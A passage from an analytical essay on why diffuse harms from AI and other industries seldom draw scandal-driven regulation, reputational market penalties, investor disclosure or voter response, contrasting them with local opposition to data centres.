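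Global warming is an extremely diffuse harm. Every country contributes to it, it builds up over decades, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular company's petrol. Burning oil was also legal, and Exxon's customers did most of the burning. The scandal was therefore about something narrower, the concealment. Written testimony for a hearing in Congress, the Senate Budget Committee's *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), accused the industry of denying Americans and Congress their right to accurate information.

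Documents can prove concealment, and people of any party can condemn it without changing their minds about the underlying harm. VICE News' *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* describes an October 2021 poll of 1,000 American adults that included an excerpt from the Exxon investigation. After reading it, more than half of respondents believed that oil and gas companies had lied. Yet the share of Republicans who said that climate change does not exist went from 14.7 to 18.0 percent, according to Truthout's *Here's How Conservatives Can Be Convinced to Blame Big Oil*. With so few Republicans in the sample, that rise could easily be chance, but the share did not fall. Data for Progress' *Oil and Gas Companies Have Too Much Power*, the work of a campaigning pollster, found that Republicans became more critical of the industry's power when they read an Exxon lobbyist's own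 claims about its influence, but that is also a view about the companies rather than emissions.

Culpepper and Lee's own experiment suggests that the diffuseness of the harm was not the main obstacle. People in Britain, France and Germany who read about Exxon's conduct wanted more climate regulation and said the issue mattered more to them. In the United States, Democrats also wanted more regulation, but Republicans did not. Culpepper explained the difference to Grossmann by distinguishing hard issues from easy ones. On a hard issue, such as banking rules, voters have to work out what they think, so new information can sway them. On an easy issue, they have a gut reaction, often one learned from their party. Climate change had become an easy issue for Americans by 2015. He also said that Americans had less stored-up anger at oil companies than Europeans did.

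A similar scandal could arise in AI if a leak showed that a developer had found in its own research that students who relied on its chatbot learned less, and had hidden the result. The company's deceit would give people a clear transgression to condemn, even though the harm itself was diffuse. But such a scandal depends on the company having studied the harm and kept a record, so a developer that never studied it would have no findings to hide.

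Scandals can also fail for reasons other than partisanship. Lee told Simon about a historically Black town near Lake Charles, Louisiana, that died as petrochemical companies polluted the area. The victims were easy to identify, but other people in the state showed little interest, which he attributes to an "empathy wall" between races.

### Objections to the theory

Lee concedes the most important weakness, telling Grossmann that the average effect on policy across all corporate scandals might be neither large nor especially positive. He and Culpepper studied the exceptions to learn how reform is possible at all, so their cases show that a scandal can lead to a law under certain conditions, but not how often that happens. Lee adds that public discontent grows each time companies get away with something, which gives the next scandal a better chance of changing policy. This claim is hard to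 test, because even a scandal that changed nothing counts as progress towards one that will.

The gains may also shrink over time. In 2018 Congress and President Trump exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Culpepper expects this pattern, in which governments go too far after a scandal and companies then gradually weaken the rules, but he thinks the public still ends up better off than if nothing had happened.

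The legal scholar Roberta Romano criticizes the laws that scandals produce. She calls it an iron law of American financial regulation that legislators act after scandals and crises, quickly and with too little information. They tend to adopt ready-made proposals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a standard example. The Republican majority in the House of Representatives still opposed it only weeks before it passed, but accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom made opposition too politically damaging.

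Culpepper accepts much of this. He told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that Sarbanes-Oxley was not perfect and that some regulation passed in such moments will be bad. He regards such regulation as a political correction in a system that money usually dominates. He argued that a government that waited for ideal policy would get whatever the richest side considered ideal, and that legislators can remove mistakes later. Kempf objected that legislators often leave bad rules in place and add new ones.

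A further difficulty with Culpepper's reply is that the companies a rule restrains have the strongest motive to remove it, and they will go after rules that work as readily as ones that don't. California's ban on weakening its privacy law deals with that problem, but if Romano is right about hasty drafting, it will also preserve mistakes. Her criticism has less force against a bill that was ready before the scandal, since it has at least had time for scrutiny. The Commission, for example, proposed the GDPR well over a year before Snowden's leaks.

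Karpf, a media scholar who admires the book, doubts that the mechanism still works, because billionaires increasingly own the outlets through which scandals reach the public. He cites the Ellison family's purchase of the television network CBS, home of the investigative programme *60 Minutes*, Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter, and Jeff Bezos's control over the Washington Post's editorial positions. To address this problem, Culpepper and Lee propose that news outlets draw up a scheme for classifying their own reporting and that an independent regulator grade the outlets on truthfulness every month. Karpf finds their remedies halfhearted. Owners can also weaken a story's effect without suppressing it. The FTX panel suggests that an outlet can report a scandal fully and still steer its audience away from regulation by emphasising a different cause.

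Prospect adds that the book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old, from before the media became as divided as they are now. Cambridge Analytica is a partial exception, since the story broke in 2018 and Californians voted for Mactaggart's second law in 2020. Culpepper answers that left- and right-wing outlets still cover corporate scandals in much the same way. He also points to the bipartisan bills in Congress to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But he told Kempf that concentrated media ownership was a hard problem.

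### Whether AI still fits

For a scandal to work as Culpepper and Lee describe, the parties must not have taken fixed sides and voters must still be open to persuasion. AI looked promising on the first condition in 2026. Culpepper told Grossmann in April that majorities of both left-wing and right-wing voters, in the United States and elsewhere, wanted more regulation of AI, though support was somewhat stronger on the left. Politicians did not divide neatly by party either. In June, Culpepper told Kempf that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, periodically demanded action against technology companies, and that Trump had proposed taking a government stake in some AI firms. The AI industry's election advertisements courted both camps, which suggests that its strategists did not want to be tied to one party.

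A scandal centred on an AI executive whom the public associates with one party could split opinion, as FTX did, even if almost everyone agreed that the executive was guilty. Culpepper and colleagues make an exception to their theory for companies whose leaders are politically active, and several AI executives are. OpenAI's president is a major funder of a super PAC, and the heads of large technology companies sat behind Trump at his inauguration. Culpepper thinks that they went out of fear and have no control over him, but voters may not distinguish that from support.

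It is less clear that views on AI are still unsettled. In 2026 Culpepper was running a survey of American opinion with Jane Gingrich, a colleague at Oxford. He gave Kempf no figures, but said that people hated data centres and the secrecy agreements under which companies buy land for them. That sounds like a gut reaction, which is typical of an easy issue. Strong feelings need not block a response to a scandal if both parties' voters share them, and they may supply the existing anger that Americans lacked towards Exxon. But people can dislike a nearby data centre without having an opinion on what chatbots should be allowed to do in schools.

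Culpepper is confident that a big enough shock would bring major AI regulation, but the shocks he has in mind are sudden. In April he named an AI system going wrong in a military setting and a financial crisis set off by doubts about whether AI companies can earn back their spending. He thought each at least as likely to start a scandal as AI's short-term effects on jobs. A law passed after a market crash would naturally deal with investors and banks. It would cover slower harms, such as the loss of entry-level work or independent news, only if someone had already drafted the provisions and was waiting for a chance to add them, as Reding and Albrecht were when Snowden's documents came out.

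## Whether customers and investors punish misconduct

A law can take years to pass even after a scandal creates demand for it, but customers can leave a company the same day and investors can sell its shares within minutes. If they did so whenever a company harmed other people, regulators would have much less to do. Economists have tested whether they do, mostly by looking at share prices on the days misconduct became public.

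### How an event study works

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it falls when they learn something that makes them expect less. Economists measure that fall with an event study. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the rest of the market. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, use about a year of trading that ends six days before the news. They then subtract the return they would have expected on the day from the return that investors actually got:

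abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and a is its usual return on a day when the market does not move.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in step with the market, so that a is 0 and b is 1. A newspaper reveals that the company misled its customers. The market rises by 1 percent that day, but the company's shares fall by 7 percent. The abnormal return is −8 percent, or a loss of $800 million. Investors expect the company to pay $200 million in fines and settlements and $100 million in refunds and repairs. The remaining $500 million is the reputational penalty.

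Researchers calculate the reputational penalty by subtraction, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. They usually learn the size of the fines much later, and they assume that investors guessed it correctly on the day. If investors in the example had expected $600 million in fines and the courts later imposed $200 million, the researcher would still report a reputational penalty of $500 million, when the true figure was $100 million.

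The expected return can be wrong too, especially when companies in the same industry affect one another. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a paper from the economics consultancy Brattle, gives the example of the rival chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD also rises, and Intel's loss looks larger against that index than it was. A scandal that frightened investors away from every AI company would lower the index, making the loss at the company responsible look smaller than it was.

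### Fraud and pollution

The penalty for accounting fraud is very large. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. News of a case tends to come out in steps, such as an admission by the company, an investigation and then formal charges, so they added up the abnormal returns on each of those days. Platinum Software's shares fell 64 percent when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it had to correct its accounts.

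Companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when their false accounts were exposed. About a quarter of that loss was a correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Expected legal penalties made up 8.8 percent of the loss, and lost reputation made up 66.6 percent. The reputational penalty was over 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

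These figures cover only companies that the authorities caught. In an average year, the authorities took action against 0.32 percent of listed companies, and nobody knows how many others had falsified their accounts. A manager who thinks they are unlikely to be caught may commit fraud even though the penalty is large.

The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules also lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, which left no measurable reputational penalty. Companies with larger legal penalties lost more. The researchers knew the legal penalty in only 148 of their 478 cases, as Engelen and colleagues point out, so the estimate is less secure than the sample size suggests.

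The original finding has held up, however. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran the analysis and got the same result. It then repeated the analysis with newer cases, in which share prices fell by less and the reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero. Fines were still the main cost of polluting, but they mattered less to the companies paying them because average legal penalties had risen more slowly than the companies' market values.

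### Who can change the terms

The usual explanation for this difference is that a company's business partners act to protect themselves. A bank that learns a borrower has falsified its accounts will charge more for the next loan, and a supplier may want payment in advance, even if neither is morally outraged. A family living downwind of a polluting factory may be much angrier, but it does not lend the factory money or buy its chemicals. The factory's customers get the same product, perhaps at a lower price because the factory saved money on filters.

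The fraud study by Karpoff and colleagues supports this explanation. Reputational losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten promises, such as a level of quality that buyers cannot check in advance. AI developers rely heavily on such promises. A business that pays for access to a model usually cannot see how the developer trained it or verify what happens to the data it sends.

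Engelen and colleagues tested the other half of the explanation, that companies suffer no reputational penalty for harming third parties. They collected 225 accusations that companies based in rich countries had been involved in human rights abuses, such as modern slavery, in poorer ones. Investors expected no legal penalties in any of these cases, so any fall in the share price would have been reputational. Over the five days around the news, the average abnormal return was −0.15 percent, which could easily be chance. The 84 accusations that appeared in major newspapers, such as the New York Times and the Guardian, did no more damage than the others. However, an average loss of half a percent, or $500 million for a company worth $100 billion, would have been hard to detect in a sample of this size.

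Other research suggests that investors react to some social harms. *Public Perception, Identification, and Market Impact of ESG events* (Pyzhov, Glover and Alexeev, 2024) used news and social media to identify environmental, social and governance events at companies. Share prices responded to social and governance events but hardly at all to environmental ones, and the response was strong in the technology industry. This could be consistent with the explanation, because "social" events can include the mistreatment of customers and employees as well as harm to outsiders.

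If the explanation is right, the penalty for an AI harm should depend on who suffers it:

| Who suffers | Example of a harm | What they can do | Likely reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A chatbot exposes private conversations | Cancel or switch | Large if a good rival exists |
| Business customers | A model gives a shop's customers wrong prices | End the contract or demand a discount | Large |
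| Workers | A developer misleads its staff about their pay | Leave or ask for more money | Large if their skills are scarce |
| Investors | A developer exaggerates its revenue | Sell, or demand a higher return | Very large |
| Third parties | Employers hire fewer beginners | Nothing directly | Close to zero |

Most of the diffuse harms that people fear from AI belong in the last row. Some fall on users, but users will penalize a developer only if they notice the harm and blame the product. A student who learns less because a chatbot does the homework may be a satisfied customer. A developer that made its chatbot refuse to write essays might lose that student to a competitor, and so be penalized for reducing the harm.

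### How markets have reacted to AI incidents

Event studies of AI incidents are fairly new, and most concern companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. The broadest, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell further at small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy led to the largest drops, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

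That order is roughly what the table predicts. An inaccurate service is worth less to its paying customers, while an unfair one often harms people who never chose it, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. But the losses may reflect expected legal costs as well as damage to reputation.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents. The study covered only five American firms, so one or two bad weeks could account for most of that loss. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days.

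Research on cyberattacks gives a reason to be careful with all such results. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers attacks from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier work, finds no significant loss across the market. Its result differs because it corrects for share prices becoming more volatile around bad news and for different companies' shares moving together. Because shares move together, a hundred incidents provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

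Fines may not move share prices much either. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examined 31 GDPR fines and concluded that investors had become indifferent to repeat offenders, which could treat fines as a cost of doing business. This is weak evidence about AI, because the companies include an airline and a clothing retailer, and the study classed serious data protection violations as violations of AI ethics. It also seems to get some dates wrong. Ireland's regulator announced a €225 million fine for WhatsApp in September 2021, but the study places it in March 2022, six months after investors learned of it.

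Businesses suffer when their chatbots embarrass them. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in systems built on language models, found that damage to reputation was the most common harm to the deployer. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the system offline. Examples include chatbots at the delivery company DPD and at a Chevrolet dealership in California. "Severe" can also mean bad international press coverage, so these businesses did not necessarily lose much money. The model's developer may be affected later if the business changes supplier or insists on a better contract.

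Investors may also act before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares the stock returns of American companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies with low scores from a ratings agency for how they managed environmental, social and governance risks returned 4 percentage points less than those with high scores, after allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI. Scores for privacy and data security had the strongest link with returns. The prices of options, which investors can use as insurance against a crash, suggested that investors saw the low-scoring companies as more exposed to a disaster.

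The same companies' shares then did very well. Among firms with high exposure to AI, a strategy of buying low-scoring shares and betting against high-scoring ones returned about 55 percent from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the extra return investors demand for taking a risk, which would make it more expensive for careless companies to raise money. A sceptic could answer that the first fall was an overreaction and that investors who ignored it profited. Under either interpretation, investors were worried about events that would cost the company money, such as data breaches and lawsuits, so a harm that never cost the company anything would not have affected its share price.

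An event study also needs a date on which investors learned something new. AI incident databases draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), but they do not always record when the news broke. Allmendinger and colleagues compared such incidents with what companies tell investors. They dated each incident from when the harm began, if the records showed this, and otherwise used the date in the database. A slow loss of entry-level jobs has no single date, so an event study would miss any gradual fall it caused in a developer's share price.

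### Users who leave and users who stay

In early 2026, many people stopped using ChatGPT over a harm that would mostly affect others. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon, and a campaign called QuitGPT accused it of accepting terms that allowed both uses, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

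Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9 percent. New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 percent that day and by another 5 percent the next, while downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on 27 February and by 51 percent on the 28th. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store.

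The number of people who left is unknown. The 9 percent is the usual day-to-day change in the number of deletions. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* describes it as ChatGPT's normal daily loss of users, but at that rate ChatGPT would lose half its users in a little over a week. The campaign claimed more than 2.5 million participants, based on website pledges, social media shares and app data, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the campaign's counter seemed to include anyone who had ticked any box on its website, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription.

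The same commenter raised a problem with boycotting any free service. Answering questions costs OpenAI money, so it may save some when a user who never paid leaves. The loss comes later, if investors see the audience shrinking and value the company at less. The boycott's effect may have lasted into the spring. According to a headline summary on Feedbagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal*, deletions were 132 percent higher in April than a year earlier and 413 percent higher in May, and growth was slowing before a planned public offering. Deletions would also rise if more people had the app than a year earlier.

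The boycott shows that users sometimes punish a company for more than their own bad experience with its product, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The contract was a single event on a known date, Americans could imagine themselves as targets of the surveillance, and a company that had just refused the same work offered a similar product. If every developer contributed to a slow harm, users would have no obvious competitor to switch to.

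The government, also a customer, pushed in the opposite direction. It had blacklisted Anthropic for its refusal, IBTimes UK reports, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Customer pressure pushes a company to do what its customers want, and a large customer may want what the public fears.

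Most users of dominant services stay after a scandal. In *Accidental Corporate Social Norms*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor David Kwok argues that they may stay even though they mind. After repeated privacy breaches at a large social media company, users may decide that their information is already exposed, or that no smaller company could protect it if such a rich one could not. They then stop believing any company's promises about privacy, so a rival gains little by offering more of it. Everyone could end up without privacy even though both users and companies would prefer to have it. Users might similarly come to accept chatbots that make things up if every chatbot they had tried did so.

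### Developers without a share price

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could run an ordinary event study on them. Private investors agree on a price when a company raises money, often months after a scandal and after much other news. Researchers can look at other companies' shares instead, as Ceccarelli and Wang did when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Companies with low scores for managing social and other risks again did worse than the rest. But that measures how investors felt about businesses using AI, not what the episode cost OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn so much from advertising that a scandal over one chatbot may barely affect their share prices.

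Researchers may have more power over a private developer than anyone else, because they are few and can easily find work at a competitor. Some have left over potential harms to the public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Researchers are also better placed than customers to notice a slow harm, because they may see internal studies before outsiders do.

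Employees don't always use their power to demand more caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he was reinstated. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Many of the employees had a financial stake in the company, so, like investors, they had a reason to keep its value high.

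## Why diffuse harms drop out of public view

Customers, investors and employees can only react to a harm they know about. They never learn of many diffuse harms, because the features that make these harms diffuse also make them hard to report, to organise against and to blame on anyone.

### Nothing happens on any particular day

Reporters need an event to write about. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds about as fast as the outlet publishes. A murder can happen between two editions of a daily paper, but a dam takes years to build, and newspapers ignore it until the opening ceremony.

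A gradual loss of entry-level jobs has no single day for reporters to cover, whereas American law practically guarantees one for a mass layoff. Under the WARN Act of 1988, most employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so reporters get a date, a place and a number. An employer that stops recruiting graduates doesn't have to give notice.

Researchers can create a news event by publishing a study of a slow trend, but such a study rarely reveals a secret or accuses anyone of wrongdoing, so the coverage tends to end before a scandal can develop. The lack of a sympathetic victim may matter less, because a victim's story added almost nothing to the effect of the bank scandals that Culpepper and his colleagues tested.

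### Why people who lose a little do nothing

Even when people know about a harm, they may not act if each of them loses only a little. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful campaign benefits everyone in the affected group, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and in a large group the work may never get done.

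Suppose an AI pricing tool makes 50 million people overpay by $20 each, a total of $1 billion, and a legal claim costs $5,000 in fees and time. Someone who claims alone and wins gets $20 back and ends up $4,980 poorer. The same is true even if one successful claim would win refunds for everybody, because the claimant still receives only $20.

The group could easily afford the claim. If all 50 million shared the cost, each would pay a hundredth of a cent. Even 1,000 people could pay $5 each and come out $15 ahead. But someone would have to find those 1,000 people, and each of them would do better by letting the other 999 pay.

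The company doesn't have this problem because it is a single organisation with $1 billion at stake. It could spend $50 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still keep 95 percent of the money.

Olson thought some large groups organise through compulsion or "selective incentives", meaning benefits that only members receive, such as insurance from a trade union. His account leaves out people who act from anger or a sense of duty, as many supporters of environmental groups do. One rich or determined person can also bear the cost for everyone, as Mactaggart did in California. Lawyers may combine millions of small claims for a share of the winnings, provided they can prove who caused the losses.

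### Many hands

Responsibility for a harm is difficult to prove when many people contributed to it. The phrase "many hands", which Nissenbaum applied to software, comes from a 1980 article about government by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He wrote that so many officials have a part in a decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision, and he rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual off. He wanted to judge each official by their own contribution, and to accept ignorance or compulsion as an excuse only in some circumstances.

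His method works best inside one organisation with records of who decided what. If a city's last independent news site closes, a search company, several chatbot developers, advertisers who left and readers who stopped clicking might all have contributed. Each could say, perhaps truthfully, that the site would have closed anyway. That leaves journalists with no culprit to pursue and the public with nobody in particular to be angry with.

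The people harmed may even have contributed to the harm. Cofone points out that AI systems draw conclusions about a person from the behaviour of similar people. Anyone who shares personal data so reveals something about others, including people who have never used the service. If an insurer then charges one of them more, that person cannot trace the higher price to any single disclosure.

When no company stands out, users may get the blame. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) write in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that most media coverage of ChatGPT's effect on higher education after its release was about cheating and other misuse by students. Cheating makes an easier story than the possibility that honest students were learning less, because it involves a rule and someone who broke it. Maitra and colleagues argue that blaming individuals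 crowds out demands for political action. They base this on research into climate debates, so for AI it is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

### Getting used to it

Slow change also deprives people of a baseline, an earlier state to compare the present with. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. They measured decline from that point and overlooked earlier losses.

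People seem to adjust to the weather even faster. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that people commented less on unusual temperatures after several years of them. They appeared to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years before.

If people adjust to AI at a similar speed, a decline in students' skills over 15 years could be large without ever seeming unusual. The lack of a baseline would also make it impossible to tell whether a fix had worked. If a developer changed its chatbot to help students learn more, but nobody had measured their learning beforehand, the developer would get little credit for the change.

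### What companies tell investors

Corporate filings are a rare measure of which AI harms companies leave out. Companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies named the kinds of harm their own AI systems were involved in. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 of the companies involved.

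Companies can't predict particular accidents in their filings, so the researchers compared types of harm. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and harm to the information ecosystem. An incident counted as disclosed if the company named its risk type in the next periodic filing, or if the company reported the specific incident. The comparison required filings from before and after each incident, which left 1,901 incidents. In its filings, Alphabet named the risk type for the Gemini message but not the one for the Turkish news sites' loss of traffic.

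Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled every incident and had to support each label with a quotation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and a person labelled 100. The person and Opus had an agreement score of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human check is more convincing than the Sonnet check because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, but it covered only about 1 percent of the incidents.

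Companies disclosed the risk type of 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems. They did so for 2 percent of social system harms, which include damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power. None of the 65 incidents involving the information ecosystem had a matching disclosure.

The gap appears even at companies that often disclose risks, so a few secretive companies do not explain it. Alphabet had warned about the relevant type of risk before 66 percent of its system failures but before none of its social system harms. At Microsoft the figures were 60 percent and zero. Disclosure of system failures improved a great deal over the decade, while disclosure of social system harms barely changed.

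Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is money. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or leave, which may cost the company money. But hardly anyone can sue over the public being less well informed. Still, companies can quickly change what they disclose in their filings. Before 2024, they failed to disclose the risk type in 85 percent of incidents where AI demeaned or stereotyped social groups, compared with only 3 percent since then.

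The size of the gap depends heavily on how finely the researchers sort the harms:

| How broadly filings must match the incident | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 33% | 98% |
| Same general area (7 areas) | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

When warnings are grouped into seven areas, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers counts as a warning about the information ecosystem. The researchers reasonably consider that too generous, but their strict match can be generous too. Almost half of the valid matches they checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Social system harms have lower match rates at every level of comparison, but the headline figure of 2 percent holds only for the strictest one.

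Social system harms are also not quite the same as diffuse harms. Only 63 of the 169 incidents in that category affected society as a whole, and companies left out nearly all the others too, including some with identifiable victims, like the Turkish outlets. How widely a harm is spread therefore can't fully explain the omissions. It does seem to matter across the full set of incidents, where companies never disclosed the risk type in 78 percent of cases that harmed society, compared with 41 percent of those that harmed individuals or organisations.

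The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not file with the commission during the period, although OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed, and the study probably understates how much goes unrecorded. Because filings are written for investors, an omission shows that a company saw no serious financial risk or chose not to disclose one, and the public may still have known about the harm.

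### The missing jobs

Some companies mention AI's effect on jobs. In August 2018, Microsoft warned investors that controversy over AI products, including over their effect on employment, could damage its brand. Eight years later, researchers still could not say how many jobs AI had eliminated.

The United States had an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its pre-pandemic path, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

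The researchers calculated the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the actual number, about 31.9 million. If the projection were just 2 percent too high, nearly half of the missing jobs would disappear. There is no list of missing workers to check the estimate against.

AI is one possible cause of the gap. Irwin and Brown note that the report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Timing can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the sharpest rise in American interest rates for decades. A better clue is that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed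 in the economy as a whole. But those industries may also have hired the most people during the boom.

Other researchers have looked for an effect on employment and not found one. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Claude to identify the occupations where AI was most common, and compared them with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI heavily, but there was no detectable difference in employment. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one covers white-collar work as a whole and the other compares occupations. Together they leave open whether AI has reduced the number of jobs, held down pay, or both.

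A harm can escape notice even when each person loses a lot. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is far more than the $20 in the pricing example, and enough to make many people angry if they knew. They are unlikely to know, because a raise they never got does not appear on a payslip.

A graduate who gets no reply to 100 applications is in a similar position. The employers may have given the work to AI, found borrowing too expensive or preferred another candidate. Even if the graduate could prove that AI was responsible, blame would fall first on the employers, who decided not to hire, and only then on the several developers whose models they use. Those developers could reply that they had sold a useful and legal product.

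### Forty towns against data centres

Voters reacted very differently to the buildings that house AI. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten American states voted on 41 measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Piqua voted to ban data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

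Some of the measures had no legal force. Redbud Consulting's tracking site, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes advisory questions as well as bans and zoning referendums. Even so, the missing jobs had led to nothing comparable.

Unlike slow harms, a proposal to build a data centre has a date, a site and usually a named company. Residents can see the land and hear the cooling fans. They also share a town council and often know one another, which makes organising easier. On this reading, a concentrated burden that is small by national standards gets a political response that a larger but scattered one does not.

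The votes are weaker evidence for that than they look, because the towns that held them were not a random sample. Mahoney reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the ballot measures. People seldom collect signatures for a ban unless many of their neighbours already want one, and towns that welcomed a data centre, or didn't care, mostly held no vote. This could explain why the results were so one-sided, though it doesn't explain why so many towns had organised opponents.

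Voters may also have been expressing a wider dislike of AI. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, writes that voters around the world have soured on the technology because of existential risks, job losses and energy use. Someone worried about a daughter's job prospects could not vote on a measure about hiring, but might have been able to vote on one about a data centre. If that worry influenced their vote, a diffuse harm did produce a political response, but it was directed at data centres because they were on the ballot.

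Opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio on the same day as the local votes, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". Most of Ohio's nearly 12 million people don't live next to a proposed site, so many who favoured the ban must have had reasons other than living near one.

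One of those reasons may be electricity prices. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Higher electricity prices are a fairly diffuse harm, since they cost millions of households a modest amount each and have several causes, including fuel prices and grid repairs. But households can compare each monthly bill with the last, and data centres are an obvious thing to blame. A measurable loss and something visible to blame may therefore matter more than whether the harm is concentrated.

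Voters also had an unusually easy way to act. Local governments control land use, so a town can refuse a building, and anyone already voting in the midterms needed only a few more seconds to mark another box. No town has similar power over how employers across the country use AI.

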